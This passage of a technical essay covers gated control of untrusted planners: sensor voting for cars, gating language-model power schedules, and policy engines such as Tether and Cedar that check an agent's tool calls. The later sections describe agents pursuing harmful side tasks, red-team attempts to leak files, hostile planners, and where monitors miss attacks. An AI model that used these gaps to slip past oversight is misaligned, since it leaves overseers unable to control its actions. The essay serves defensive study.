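| Any of three requests it | about 3,000 | 0.001 |
| At least two of three request it | about 3 | about 3 |

The majority vote reduces both kinds of error because it goes wrong only if at least two channels are wrong at once. The 2025 framework gives the same reason for using it. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, argued against braking whenever any one sensor requests it. He said this would triple unnecessary braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* (2025).

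This works only if the errors are close to independent. If heavy rain made two channels wrong together in 10 of every million situations, those errors alone would outnumber the 3 in the table.

Voting is also limited because many driving decisions aren't yes-or-no questions. Mobileye (2024) gives the example of three systems where one recommends turning left, another turning right and the third going straight, so no option has a majority. Three estimates of where a lane runs will also nearly always differ slightly.

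Mobileye's scheme for handling such conflicts is called Primary–Guardian–Fallback. The primary system proposes a path, and the guardian checks only whether that path is valid. The car follows the path if it is valid and otherwise follows one from the fallback system. Because the guardian's output is yes or no, the scheme never needs a majority among different paths.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, state a theorem about this scheme. If each system fails independently with a probability of at most *ε*, the combined system fails with a probability on the order of *ε*². This is easy to check, because the car follows a bad path only in these cases:

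- The primary proposes a bad path and the guardian accepts it.
- The primary proposes a bad path, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback's path is also bad.
- The primary proposes a good path, the guardian wrongly rejects it, and the fallback's path is bad.

Each case requires two failures. If each of the three systems fails with probability *ε*, the total failure probability is 3*ε*² − 2*ε*³, the same as for a majority vote. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, that is again about 3 in a million. The two methods are equivalent for a yes-or-no braking decision because, when the camera (primary) and radar (guardian) disagree, the lidar (fallback), which measures distances with laser light, must agree with one of them.

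A good fallback also makes false alarms less disruptive. If the guardian wrongly rejects a good path, the car follows another path, which is usually good too, and the passengers may notice nothing. When the only fallback is emergency braking, every false alarm causes an unnecessary stop. City Safety was a fallback of that kind, which partly explains why engineers would be reluctant to let it override a complete driving system.

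Mobileye has also tried to make its channels independent. Its *True Redundancy* describes two development cars, one that drives with cameras alone and one that drives with radar and lidar alone. The production design combines the two subsystems. This is stronger evidence of independence than having many sensors, because each subsystem must be able to drive without the other's data. The design doesn't establish how often both subsystems would fail in the same situation.

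BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which lets the driver look away from the road in some conditions, uses a related published rule. A "comfort channel" normally controls the car using combined data from all the sensors. Separate channels each use one type of sensor to check whether the car's current state breaks a safety constraint. If at least two of them find a violation, the car switches to a safe fallback path. A warning from only one channel therefore can't trigger an emergency stop, whether the warning is false or correct.

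With only one checker, nothing can outvote a false alarm. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several architectures and lists this weakness for designs in which a single safety channel can trigger the switch. It also notes that such a channel can't catch an error in the main system if both err at the same time. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a more elaborate design in which several learned perception models vote. A monitor excludes any model that becomes inconsistent with the others, and a separate path without AI is the fallback.

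### Nvidia's two stacks in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

The chipmaker Nvidia supplies a driving system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA that runs two complete sets of driving software, or *stacks*, in parallel. The learned stack is "end-to-end", meaning that a neural network turns camera images into a path for the car. The classical stack divides the work among separate components, such as perception and planning, that engineers can test individually. Nvidia says the learned stack does the core driving and the classical stack adds redundancy and safety guardrails.

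Hawkins (2026), in *Nvidia's head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan*, quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on why the car needs both a learned and a classical driving stack. Huang says of the learned model, Alpamayo, that "we don't know what it can't do". In Simplex terms, the learned stack is the policy and the classical stack provides the fallback. A component Nvidia calls the "policy and safety evaluator" chooses between them.

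Three Nvidia representatives have described that choice differently. Xinzhou Wu, who runs the company's automotive business, says in The Verge's *Even Nvidia's head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026) that the classical stack checks that the learned stack's path is safe "at every frame". According to TechInformed (2026), Huang explained that the evaluator returns control to a simpler system when it isn't confident about the situation. According to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), Sarah Tariq, a vice president at the company, said that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the learned stack's.

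These could all partly describe one mechanism, but they would lead to different behaviour. Suppose a delivery van is blocking the lane and a bus is approaching. The learned stack plans to pass the van before the bus arrives, while the classical stack plans to wait.

If the evaluator only checks safety, the car passes the van whenever the plan leaves enough room. If it relies on confidence, the car may wait because the scene is unusual, even though passing is safe, or carry out a dangerous plan because the confidence score is too high. If it scores both paths for safety and comfort, the result depends on how much weight comfort gets.

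Only the first version resembles a Simplex gate, and its check would still have to keep the car in the recoverable set. None of these descriptions specifies the test, the thresholds, or what happens when neither path passes.

They also don't reveal how often the stacks disagree. Tariq's "usually" is the closest they come to an intervention rate. Hawkins reports an Nvidia executive's claim that drivers had to take over from Nvidia's system about as often as from Tesla's. That rate measures disagreement between the car and the driver, so it would miss every conflict between the stacks that the evaluator resolved without the driver.

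### How independent the two stacks are

A second stack protects against the first one's errors only to the extent that it doesn't share them. Quartz reports that an Nvidia test car had 10 cameras, five radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors. The published descriptions don't list which of these each stack uses, whereas Mobileye specifies which sensors belong to which subsystem. Nvidia says the architecture provides redundancy in "sensing, planning and execution", but two stacks could process the same camera images differently and still fit that description. RoboHorizon reports that the entire demonstration system ran on a single Orin chip.

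If the evaluator checks paths using the classical stack's perception data, that stack acts as both guardian and fallback. If it then detects an obstacle that isn't there, the learned stack's good path is rejected and replaced with an unnecessary stop. A single error can therefore cause false braking, while a missed hazard still requires both stacks to fail. This is the error pattern of two channels where either can trigger braking, so Mobileye's theorem would not apply. An evaluator with its own perception data would avoid this, but Nvidia has not described its evaluator in enough detail to establish which data it uses.

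The stacks may also differ in timing. Wu told The Verge that a classical stack usually takes several hundred milliseconds to turn sensor data into a path, while Nvidia's learned model takes less than 100. At 20 m/s, a car travels 6 metres in 300 milliseconds and 2 metres in 100. The classical stack can still deliver a result for every frame by processing several frames at once, but each result may be based on older images than the path it is checking. The learned stack could therefore be the first to detect a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb. In that case, the faster, less predictable stack would have the correct path, and the evaluator should not force it to follow the classical stack's path.

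### Which learned model runs in the car

Nvidia's statements about Alpamayo are hard to reconcile. Nvidia says on its product page that Alpamayo is deployed on the learned stack, but it has also described its large Alpamayo models as teachers that developers use to train smaller models for cars. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the first public version, Alpamayo 1, has 10 billion parameters and is intended for researchers. A later model, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 32 billion, according to Nvidia's *Redefining Auto Innovation With AI and Digitalization*.

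Wu's interview supports the second account. He said a model able to reason in language will arrive with the next generation of vehicles, because the current generation has limited computing power. Today's CLA most likely runs a smaller model that Nvidia developed with help from the larger ones and markets under the same name. Published tests of the large models therefore may not describe the one in the car.

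Nvidia's safety argument for this car depends on the learned policy as well as the executor. Wu said that his team produces about 10 versions of the learned model and runs five million simulated tests a day, and he listed this testing alongside the classical stack as part of what makes the product safe. The testing is a sensible precaution, but if the separation claim held for this car, its safety wouldn't depend on which model it ran.

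### Certification and the driver

Nvidia calls its classical stack "safety-certified", and TechInformed quotes Huang as saying that "every single line of code, the chip, the system" was certified. Wu said the relevant standard is ISO 26262, which sets out how carmakers should develop and test electronic systems so that malfunctions don't create unreasonable risks. Following it makes faults less likely and easier to find. The standard doesn't define which path is safe when a van blocks the lane and a bus is approaching, so engineers need a separate rule for that.

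Mobileye announced in May 2026 that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had certified its approach to driverless cars, but the certification is not a proof either. Mobileye has published a theorem about how its three systems combine. The theorem takes each system's failure rate and the systems' independence as given, so engineers still have to establish both from road data and tests.

For now, the CLA's driver remains responsible. At the January 2026 launch, the head of Mercedes-Benz called the system "a very sophisticated level two system", according to Constellation Research. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. As in Tempe, the final fallback is a person, and people pay less attention when they seldom have to intervene.

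Driverless taxis will not have that fallback. In March 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced it would launch them with Uber in Los Angeles and San Francisco in the first half of 2027. Wu says Nvidia's driverless design will have full redundancy in sensors and software. Its more expensive sensor package includes 14 cameras, seven radars and three lidars, enough hardware for separate channels if the software keeps their data apart. The evaluator will have to handle every disagreement without a driver, including when it rejects the learned path and the classical stack has no safe alternative.

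## Scheduling power with an untrusted planner and an exact checker

A power grid operator can plan hours ahead, but computing time is still a problem. A solver may need many seconds to find a cheap schedule that satisfies every rule, and it has to start again whenever conditions change. A language model can draft a schedule much faster, but the draft may break the rules or waste money.

In June 2026, researchers published *certificate-gated prefix acceptance*, a method that follows the language model's draft for as long as it is legal and cheap, and otherwise calls the solver. They tested it on three simulated tasks: running a battery, managing the energy use of buildings, and deciding which power stations to switch on (*unit commitment*). The language model is the policy, a checker and a cost test form the gate, and the solver is the fallback. The researchers call the checker and the solver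 "trusted", meaning that their argument assumes both are correct.

The idea comes from computer processors, which guess their next steps and start them early. Ye, Ahuja and colleagues applied it to AI agents in *Speculative Actions* (2025), keeping a guessed action only if it matches the slower system's choice. That rule is too strict for power schedules. If two identical power stations are available, starting either one costs the same, but the rule would reject a draft that starts a different one from the solver's plan. Certificate-gated acceptance allows the draft to differ from that plan if the difference costs little.

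### How much of a draft the gate accepts

For the battery, the model receives the time, the charge level, the operating limits, and forecasts of demand, solar output and prices. It returns a list of actions, one per hour. The system then works through these steps:

1. The checker predicts the result of each action in turn and stops at the first one that breaks a rule. The gate discards that action and everything after it.
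2. The cost test looks for the longest remaining run of actions from the start of the draft, called a *prefix*, that is cheap enough.
3. The system carries out that prefix. If no prefix passes, or the model's output isn't a readable list, the solver takes over.
4. The model drafts again from the new state.

The cost test uses an estimate *V*(*s*) of what it would cost the solver to finish the schedule from state *s*. If a prefix costs *g* and leads from *s* to *s*′, the gate accepts it only if

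*g* + *V*(*s*′) ≤ *V*(*s*) + *τ*|*V*(*s*)|,

where *τ* is a tolerance that the engineer chooses.

Suppose the estimated remaining cost is 100 and the tolerance is 2%, so the limit is 102. The first three steps of a draft cost 31 and leave an estimated 70, for a total of 101, so they pass. The first four steps cost 45 and leave an estimated 60, for a total of 105, so the gate accepts only the first three and drops the fourth, even though it is legal.

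Each accepted prefix gets a new allowance of 2% of the remaining cost, so the extra cost of the whole schedule can exceed 2%. If the gate accepts prefixes when the remaining cost is 100, 70 and 40, the allowances are 2, 1.4 and 0.8, and the schedule can cost up to 104.2. If it accepted 48 single steps while the remaining cost fell evenly from 100 to zero, the allowances would add up to 49. Longer prefixes therefore tighten the cost guarantee as well as saving time.

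Errors in the estimate add to this. If *V* is wrong by at most *ε*, each accepted prefix can cost up to (2 + *τ*)*ε* more than its allowance. In the example, suppose the true remaining costs are 97 at the start and 73 after three steps, so the estimate is wrong by 3 both times. The prefix then raises the total from 97 to 104, an excess of 7, although the gate calculated 1.

### Why legality and cost need separate tests

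An error in the cost estimate can waste money, but it can't make the checker approve a forbidden action, because the checker never uses the estimate. If one learned score combined cost and legality, an illegal draft could pass because the score overestimated its savings. Engineers can therefore tolerate approximation in the cost test but not in the legality test, where it could let a violation through.

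A model trained with feedback from a checker still needs a checker when it runs. *PowerAtlas* (2026) used such feedback to train language models to plan electricity supply and computing work together. Training reduced the average size of the violations by 89% to 98%, but one model's schedules still had violations averaging 216.6 megawatt-hours, mostly unmet demand.

A legality test without a cost test is also inadequate. The developers of certificate-gated acceptance ran the same forecast-based planner through 100 simulated battery schedules with three different cost tests. They measured *regret*, the extra cost compared with letting the solver choose every step:

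| Cost test | Reduction in solver calls | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None (accept every legal step) | 100% | 44.5% |
| Learned estimate | 60.4% | 0.63% |
| Learned estimate with an allowance for its error | 37.2% | 0.02% |

None of these schedules broke a rule, so a safety filter like those used on robots would not have intervened. The planner and the solver disagreed only about which legal actions to take, but always following the planner raised the cost of the schedules by nearly half.

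In a separate set of battery tests, raising the tolerance from 4% to 12% increased median regret from 0.6% to 3.2%, and raising it to 20% increased regret to 20.7%. The reduction in solver calls grew only from 60% to 83%.

The planner's schedules can cost less than the solver's. The developers trained a planner on one season and tested it on 18 days from another. Behind the gate, its schedules were cheaper than the solver's on 15 of those days and cost 13.7% less on average. The solver was short-sighted and replanned at every step, while the planner could commit to several steps at once. Even the simpler forecast-based planner produced cheaper schedules than the solver on 12 days, so much of the advantage probably came from the solver's weakness. The cost guarantee is relative to this solver, and the developers do not claim that either schedule is the cheapest possible.

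### Six language models and some hostile planners

The developers put six language models into the battery system without training them for the task. All six used the same instructions, checker, cost estimate and solver, so this was a direct test of whether engineers can replace the policy and keep the executor. Each model produced 50 schedules:

| Model | Schedules with a violation, model alone | Regret, model alone | Regret behind the gate | Reduction in solver calls |
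|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 42.1% | 6.8% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 35.3% | 6.1% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 34.9% | 3.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0% | 36.2% | 9.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% | not comparable | 2.0% | 53.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 98% | not comparable | 3.2% | 66.7% |

No schedule broke a rule when the gate was used. Two models that nearly always failed without the gate were still useful with it, because a single illegal action invalidates a schedule and the gate could use the legal steps before that action. Gemma-4-E4B had the lowest regret with the gate, probably because the solver made more of its decisions.

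The quality of the drafts, rather than model size, predicted how many solver calls the system saved. When the developers mixed random legal actions with the solver's own choices, the saving rose steadily from 24% with only random actions to 90% with only the solver's choices.

The experiments also included a planner trained by reinforcement learning. Acting alone, it never broke a rule, but its regret was 0.503, or about 50% extra cost. Behind the gate, its regret fell to 0.074. All of this improvement came from the cost test and the solver, and none from the legality test.

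Other planners were adversarial. They had full information about how the checker, the cost estimate and the solver worked, but could not alter them. One searched for the worst possible violation at every step, and when run alone it broke a rule in every schedule. When it ran behind the gate, no schedule broke a rule, because the gate rejected all its drafts and the solver made every decision. The system therefore saved no solver calls.

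The developers trained a subtler attacker to propose legal but expensive actions. It had a regret of 57% alone and 1.4% behind the gate, where it still cut solver calls by 33%. On the unit-commitment task, however, an attacker with no limit on the costs it could propose pushed the schedules beyond the intended cost limit. It still caused no violations, as expected when cost and legality are tested separately.

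### How much time the drafts save

The savings depend on how slow the solver is. In the large unit-commitment test, the solver averaged 11.4 seconds per decision when it worked with Qwen3-8B. Drafting took 0.23 seconds, estimating costs took 3 milliseconds, and checking legality took less than one. The developers compared several methods on 50 schedules of 48 steps each:

| Method | Average speed-up | Regret |
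|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B behind the gate | 2.96 times | 2.1% |
| "Change nothing" behind the gate | 1.79 times | 1.5% |
| Solver replans only when its last plan runs out or fails | 1.07 times | 1.2% |

The 2.96 figure is the average of the speed-ups for individual schedules, so a few very large speed-ups have a lot of weight. In total computing time, the system was 2.02 times as fast as the solver alone. It was faster on every schedule, but its worst-case regret was 15.5%.

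The second planner proposes to leave every power station as it is, so most of the benefit doesn't require a language model. The comparison also favours Qwen3-8B, because its tolerance was 15% and the simple planner's was 4%. With a tolerance of 4% for both, the speed-up in total computing time was 1.85 for Qwen3-8B and 1.79 for the simple planner. A utility might reasonably decide that this small difference isn't worth the trouble of running a language model.

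Accepting a whole draft can be better than accepting part of it if the only goal is to reduce solver time. In *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (2023), a neural network proposes a complete plan, and the system uses it only if it is safe and has a lower objective value than a plan built from the last safe one. The developers of certificate-gated acceptance tested a version of this on the battery, with the same network for both methods. Accepting whole plans gave a regret of 2.3% and needed no solver calls, while accepting prefixes gave 0.8% with 87% fewer calls. When they raised the tolerance until prefix acceptance eliminated 98% of the calls, its regret rose to 3.0%, higher than for whole plans.

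The model can also make only some of the scheduling decisions. In *Structure-Aware Commitment Reduction for Network-Constrained Unit Commitment with Solver-Preserving Guarantees* (2026), a language model fixes a few on/off choices that rarely change under similar conditions, and the solver decides everything else. The solver still runs every time, but on a smaller problem. Poor choices by the model can make that problem slow or impossible to solve, so the system can check whether the remaining stations could meet demand and, if not, have the model choose differently.

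### When the solver has no legal action

The guarantee of certificate-gated acceptance depends on the solver always finding a legal action, which isn't always possible on a real grid. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) uses a solver to tell power stations how much to generate. If the rules conflict, the solver breaks, or "relaxes", some of them. According to AEMO's *WEM Relaxed Constraints* (2025), the solver for the Western Australian market relaxed at least one rule in 7,932 of 26,208 intervals (30%) between April and June 2025.

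Nearly 97% of the relaxations were to limits on how quickly a plant can increase its output. Relaxing that limit in a calculation doesn't make the plant respond faster, so the plant may miss its target. The number of relaxations also varied sharply by month, falling from 4,511 in May to 165 in June. A test of the planner on June's data alone would have included few of these conflicts.

AEMO's *Constraint Relaxation Procedure* (2017) gives a worked example from Australia's National Electricity Market. A region needs 300 megawatts. Its own power station can supply 100 and a power line from the neighbouring region can carry 150, so it is 50 megawatts short. The solver compares the penalties for breaking each rule:

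| Way to close the gap | Penalty per hour |
|---|---|
| Overload the line by 50 MW | $21.3 million |
| Leave 50 MW of demand unsupplied | $106.5 million |
| Schedule 50 MW more than the station can produce | $262.7 million |

The solver overloads the line, because AEMO considers a short overload less serious than cutting off customers. The solver's penalties set an order of priority and are not real costs. A gate that accepts only legal actions would reject every draft here, including one identical to the solver's answer. Engineers would need a different specification for such cases, for example that the executor never breaks a more important rule when breaking a less important one would be enough.

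Legal steps can also lead to a state with no legal continuation. Suppose demand is 380 megawatts, and a planner switches off a station because the others can supply 400. The station must then stay off for four hours. Two hours later, demand reaches 450 megawatts and the grid is 50 megawatts short. If the draft ends before then, a checker that examines only its steps will find nothing wrong.

The state at the end of that draft is safe but not recoverable. The cost test might reject the draft if the estimate accounted for the cost of the shortage, but safety would then depend on a learned estimate, which the separate legality test was meant to prevent. To avoid this, the checker would have to confirm that the solver can finish the schedule legally from the last accepted state.

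### When the plant differs from the checker's model

All tests of certificate-gated acceptance ran in simulation, and in the main ones the checker predicted the next state exactly. These tests can't measure how often a real battery or power station would behave differently from the model.

The developers tested a less accurate checker by adding random errors to its predictions for the battery. With errors of up to 20% of the state's range, the system still broke no rules, but its saving in solver calls fell from 63.5% to 44.5%. This is encouraging, but it may partly reflect how seldom the planner proposed illegal actions, since random errors can make an illegal action look legal as well as the reverse. The developers tested hostile planners only with the exact checker, and combining a hostile planner with an inaccurate checker would be a much harder test.

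Errors in the estimated charge of real batteries also tend to persist. The control system can't measure charge directly, and voltage is little help in many grid batteries because they use lithium iron phosphate cells, whose voltage barely changes between roughly 15% and 90% charge. *Optimal Battery Bidding under Decision-Dependent State-of-Charge Uncertainties* (Brändle and Hug, 2026) reports that the error can grow to 20% of capacity or more.

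Suppose a battery reports 4 megawatt-hours of stored energy but holds only 2. A draft discharges 1.5 in each of the next two hours. The checker calculates that 1 will remain and approves the draft, but the battery runs out during the second hour. Calling the solver wouldn't help, because it uses the same wrong charge level.

A safety margin can cover the error, but it reduces how much reserve power a battery owner can sell. Brändle and Hug simulated a 10-megawatt, 10 megawatt-hour battery whose owner is paid to keep power in reserve. The battery must be able to charge or discharge at the promised rate for half an hour. Ignoring small losses, the owner could promise the full 10 megawatts when the battery is half full, because it has 5 megawatt-hours to deliver and 5 of free space. Allowing for a 2 megawatt-hour error in either direction leaves only 3 of each, which cuts the promise to 6 megawatts.

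Their best method used a margin that varied with the expected error. It sometimes charged or discharged the battery far enough to determine the true charge level from the voltage, which allowed a smaller margin. In their simulations, this earned more than a fixed margin and still kept the reserves reliable. A scheduler that treats the charge level as exact would have no reason to do this, because it would add cost without any apparent benefit.

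### When the calibration data no longer fit

The cost guarantee also needs a bound on the estimate's error. The developers obtained one by *conformal calibration*, which involved measuring the errors in 408 simulated states and choosing a range wide enough to cover a set share of them. The battery estimate came with its own range, meant to contain the true cost 80% of the time, but they had to make it about eight times as wide to reach that figure. After calibration, a range meant to cover 90% of new states covered 90.0% for the battery and 91.7% for the buildings.

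These percentages apply to one state at a time, but a guarantee for a complete 48-step schedule has to hold at up to 49 states. For 90% confidence overall, the developers' proof allows each state an error probability of 0.1/49, or about 0.2%. The usual formula then takes the *k*th smallest of *n* measured errors, where *k* is (1 − 0.1/49)(*n* + 1) rounded up. With *n* = 408, *k* is 409, which is more than the number of measured errors, so the formula gives no finite bound. A finite bound would need at least 489 calibration states.

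More data don't help if the system later visits different states. The proof assumes that the calibration states are representative of those the system will meet, but using a new planner can change which states those are. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, show how badly this can go in a simple control problem. A system must keep *x* at or above zero. Its model predicts that a positive command *u* raises *x*, but the real system follows

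d*x*/d*t* = −(1 + *x*)*u*,

so a positive command lowers it. During calibration, the controller sends only negative commands. These raise *x*, so nothing goes wrong, and the measurements give an error bound *r*. A safety filter then uses the faulty model with *r* as its margin. At *x* = 0 it sends a command of at least *r*, which pushes *x* below zero. The model's error there is at least 2*r*, twice the bound, because the calibration data contained no positive commands.

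They address this by changing the controller in small steps, limiting how much each change could increase the error, and collecting new calibration data after each one. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also starts from a policy known to be safe, but gives more weight to calibration data that resemble what the new policy will encounter. It notes that the quantities needed for this weighting are hard to evaluate when the data have many dimensions.

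In the power-scheduling method, calibration affects only the cost test, so outdated data lead to overspending rather than illegal actions. A utility could limit the overspending by comparing estimated with actual costs and recalibrating after it changes the planner, the fuel contracts or the mix of power stations. It should also limit how many drafts a planner may submit for one decision, since repeated attempts make it easier to find a plan whose cost is misestimated.

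## Language-model agents behind a verified policy engine

The rules for a battery limit quantities such as charge and power, but a language-model agent that answers customers, edits files or moves money needs rules about who may do what, and often about what must have happened first. The agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that do things such as look up an order or send a payment. A *policy engine* sits between the agent and its tools and checks each call.

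Security engineers use "policy" to mean the written rules, while in reinforcement learning it means the component that chooses actions. Here "policy" has the reinforcement learning meaning and refers to the agent. The engine is the gate, and the written rules are called rules.

Suppose a shop's agent handles refunds. The rules permit refunds below $500 if a manager approved them within the past hour, and forbid any refund more than 90 days after the order. One call goes like this:

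1. The agent proposes a refund of $300 on a particular order.
2. The engine gathers the facts: the user the agent is working for, the details of the call, and its own record of earlier calls.
3. It allows the call if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it.
4. If the engine allows the call, the tool runs. Otherwise the agent receives a denial and nothing happens.
5. The engine adds the outcome to its record.

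Some of these facts are more reliable than others. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon Web Services, gives the example of a discount for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the language model cannot alter, but the model supplies the quantity. The engine will refuse the discount if the quantity is 40, but if the model enters 50, the engine can't check whether the customer asked for that many.

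### Tether: rules that depend on earlier actions

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, present an engine for agents that type commands into a Linux terminal. Their example involves a confidential list of a company's servers. The agent may read the list, and it may upload status reports to an outside website. It takes three steps:

| Step | Label on the report beforehand | Decision |
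|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow |
| Copy the server list over the report | Public | Allow, and relabel the report "sensitive" |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | Deny |

The first and third commands are identical, so an engine that looked at one command at a time would have to treat them alike.

Tether's state consists of a label for every file and network address, a label for the information the agent has taken in so far, and the agent's privilege level. Each label records a confidentiality level (public, internal, sensitive or secret) and whether the source is trusted. Tether describes everything the agent does using 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading, each with a fixed effect on the labels. A copy is labeled at least as confidential as the original. When the agent reads a file, the agent's label rises to at least the file's, and so does the label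 of anything the agent writes afterwards.

The single rule "allow an upload only if the file is public" therefore works however many times a file has been copied. An engine that kept only a log of past calls would need a separate rule for each number of copies, or a broad rule that also blocked harmless uploads.

A command's text often doesn't show what the command will do, because it may start a script that does almost anything. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system. It records the command's requests to the operating system, translates them into the 11 kinds of action, and checks those against the rules. If they all pass, Tether applies the file changes to the real file system; otherwise, it discards them. A proxy holds each network request until the engine has checked everything the command has done so far.

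### What the Lean proofs establish

Sistla and colleagues wrote the rules and the engine in Lean, a language for both programs and machine-checked proofs. Some of their proofs hold for any set of rules. For example, adding a permissive rule never overrides an existing denial, the order of the rules doesn't matter, and a denied action leaves the engine's state unchanged.

Other proofs concern the 24 rules they used in their tests. The user describes a bad state, such as "secret data has reached the agent". The theorem is that no sequence of allowed actions, however long, leads there:

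for every sequence *ā*, bad(exec(*S*₀, *ā*)) is false,

where *S*₀ is the starting state and exec gives the state after the actions in *ā*.

The proof is by induction, as for the Simplex gate. It shows that no single allowed action can lead from an acceptable state to a bad one. In the example, only reading a file or receiving data from the network can raise the agent's own label. One rule denies the first when the data are secret, and another denies the second, so an agent that starts without secret data never obtains any.

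Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of this kind, including that sensitive data can reach only local machines and the application's own services. A language model helped write the proofs, which is safe because Lean checks every step. If a property doesn't hold, the model looks for a sequence of actions that violates it.

The theorems cover the 11 abstract actions, so they apply to real commands only if Tether translates those commands correctly. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation but did not prove it correct. They generated random chains of file operations, ran each with real commands, and compared the resulting labels and decisions with the model's predictions. They also instructed an agent to leak a file or alter a protected one, and fixed the gaps it exposed. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether, but this test covered only 10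 tasks in a simple artificial environment.

The proofs also take the initial labels as given. Files are public by default, so if an administrator forgets to mark a confidential file, the engine will let the agent upload it without violating any theorem.

### Tether and a language-model checker on the same runs

Sistla and colleagues replayed recordings of coding agents from two benchmarks. In some runs the agent did only its assigned task, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a second language model reviews each command. They tested Auto Mode with its default instructions and again with Tether's rules added:

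| Checker | Attacks blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Harmless runs blocked | Attacks blocked, LinuxArena | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode, default | 86.9% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's rules | 82.4% | 14.7% | 98.6% | 1.7% |

On MonitoringBenchHonest, Tether was better in both respects. On LinuxArena, the choice is less obvious. With Tether's rules, Auto Mode missed 2 of 145 attacks but blocked only 23 of 1,372 harmless runs, while Tether blocked 69. A company that suffers more from interruptions than from occasional leaks might prefer the language model. However, Auto Mode could reach different verdicts on the same run, and it sometimes allowed connections that its rules prohibited.

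The comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs in which Tether could model every action. Another 28.2% of runs in the first benchmark and 22.1% in the second require judging content, such as whether an edit to a permitted file is malicious, and no engine of this kind can do that. A further 36.3% and 71.5% involve background processes or databases, where Tether can only block the whole operation or ask the user. If these are all shares of the same total, Tether's detailed tracking covers about 36% of the first benchmark and 6% of the second. Sistla and colleagues also refined the rules by testing them on benchmark recordings, so the engine may block more harmless work on unfamiliar tasks.

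Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved protected-file changes that the task hadn't called for, and 7 involved undeclared websites. Sistla and colleagues consider these 57 denials correct. In the other 17, a command such as a search through every folder had opened a confidential file. Tether can't detect whether a program used what it read, so it treats everything the program read as used.

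When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most blocked runs are harmless. If one run in 1,000 is malicious and Tether blocks that run along with 4.7% of the others, about 47 of every 48 blocked runs will be harmless.

Learned checkers can judge things that are hard to write as rules. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use one to check programs that operate a desktop computer. Before each action that would change something, a vision-language model looks at the screen and answers whether the action should run now. The system blocks the action if the model's probability of "no" reaches a set threshold. By changing the threshold, engineers can trade missed errors for false alarms, but they have no guarantee against either.

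*GURU* points out, however, that a second model is often not an independent check, because it shares the first model's training and blind spots. Sistla and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by having a classifier judge what an action means and the engine apply the rules to that judgement. Any guarantee would then depend on the classifier being right.

### Cedar: a proved model and separate production code

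Tether's prototype runs its Lean definitions directly. The developers of Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access rules, decided against this because Lean has few libraries and few experienced programmers. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) explain that they wrote the system twice, once in Lean and once in Rust. The Lean model has 1,673 lines, plus 5,714 lines of proofs, and the Rust production code has 15,693 lines.

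The proofs show that Cedar's formal model denies every request that matches a "forbid" rule or matches no "permit" rule. Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error while running, so a misspelt field name could silently disable a "forbid" rule. A validator catches such mistakes before the rules are used, and the team also proved that, in the model, no rule that passes the validator causes a type error.

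None of these proofs applies to the Rust code. The team compares the two versions by *differential testing*, in which a program generates random rules, data and requests, runs both versions on them, and reports any difference. Each daily test runs for six hours and usually covers millions of cases. For Rust code with no Lean counterpart, such as the rule parser, the team tests general properties instead, for example that printing a rule and parsing the result gives the same rule.

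| Method | Bugs found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proving properties of the model | 4 | The validator could run for ever |
| Comparing the model with the Rust code | 10 | Only the Rust code accepted octal numbers in internet addresses |
| Testing properties of the Rust code | 11 | The formatter deleted comments |

When the two versions disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. In one case, the Lean model wrongly rejected a valid internet address. In another, the two versions measured the length of a text differently, and the team decided to drop the feature because it confused users.

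Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed. One was in the Rust code for the operator that checks whether a user belongs to a group, which many access rules rely on. The tests never generated an input that triggered it. So although there is unusually strong evidence that Cedar's production engine is correct, it is not strictly verified.

### How Cedar controls agents' tool calls

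In Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, a gateway between the agent and its remote tools blocks any call not permitted by a Cedar rule. When the agent requests a list of tools, the gateway omits those that the rules would always deny, which is a form of masking. It still has to check calls to the listed tools, because the rules may permit a tool only for some customers or amounts.

Administrators can describe rules in ordinary language and have a language model translate them into Cedar. An analysis program then checks the rules for logical errors, such as a rule that never permits anything because it requires a customer to be both gold and platinum. It can also compare two versions of the rules. In AWS's example, a discount rule excludes limited editions, and an administrator narrows the exclusion to orders of more than 200. The analysis finds that the new version permits more,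 including an order of 73 that the old one blocked, even though the extra condition looks stricter. The analysis can't determine whether 200 is a sensible limit.

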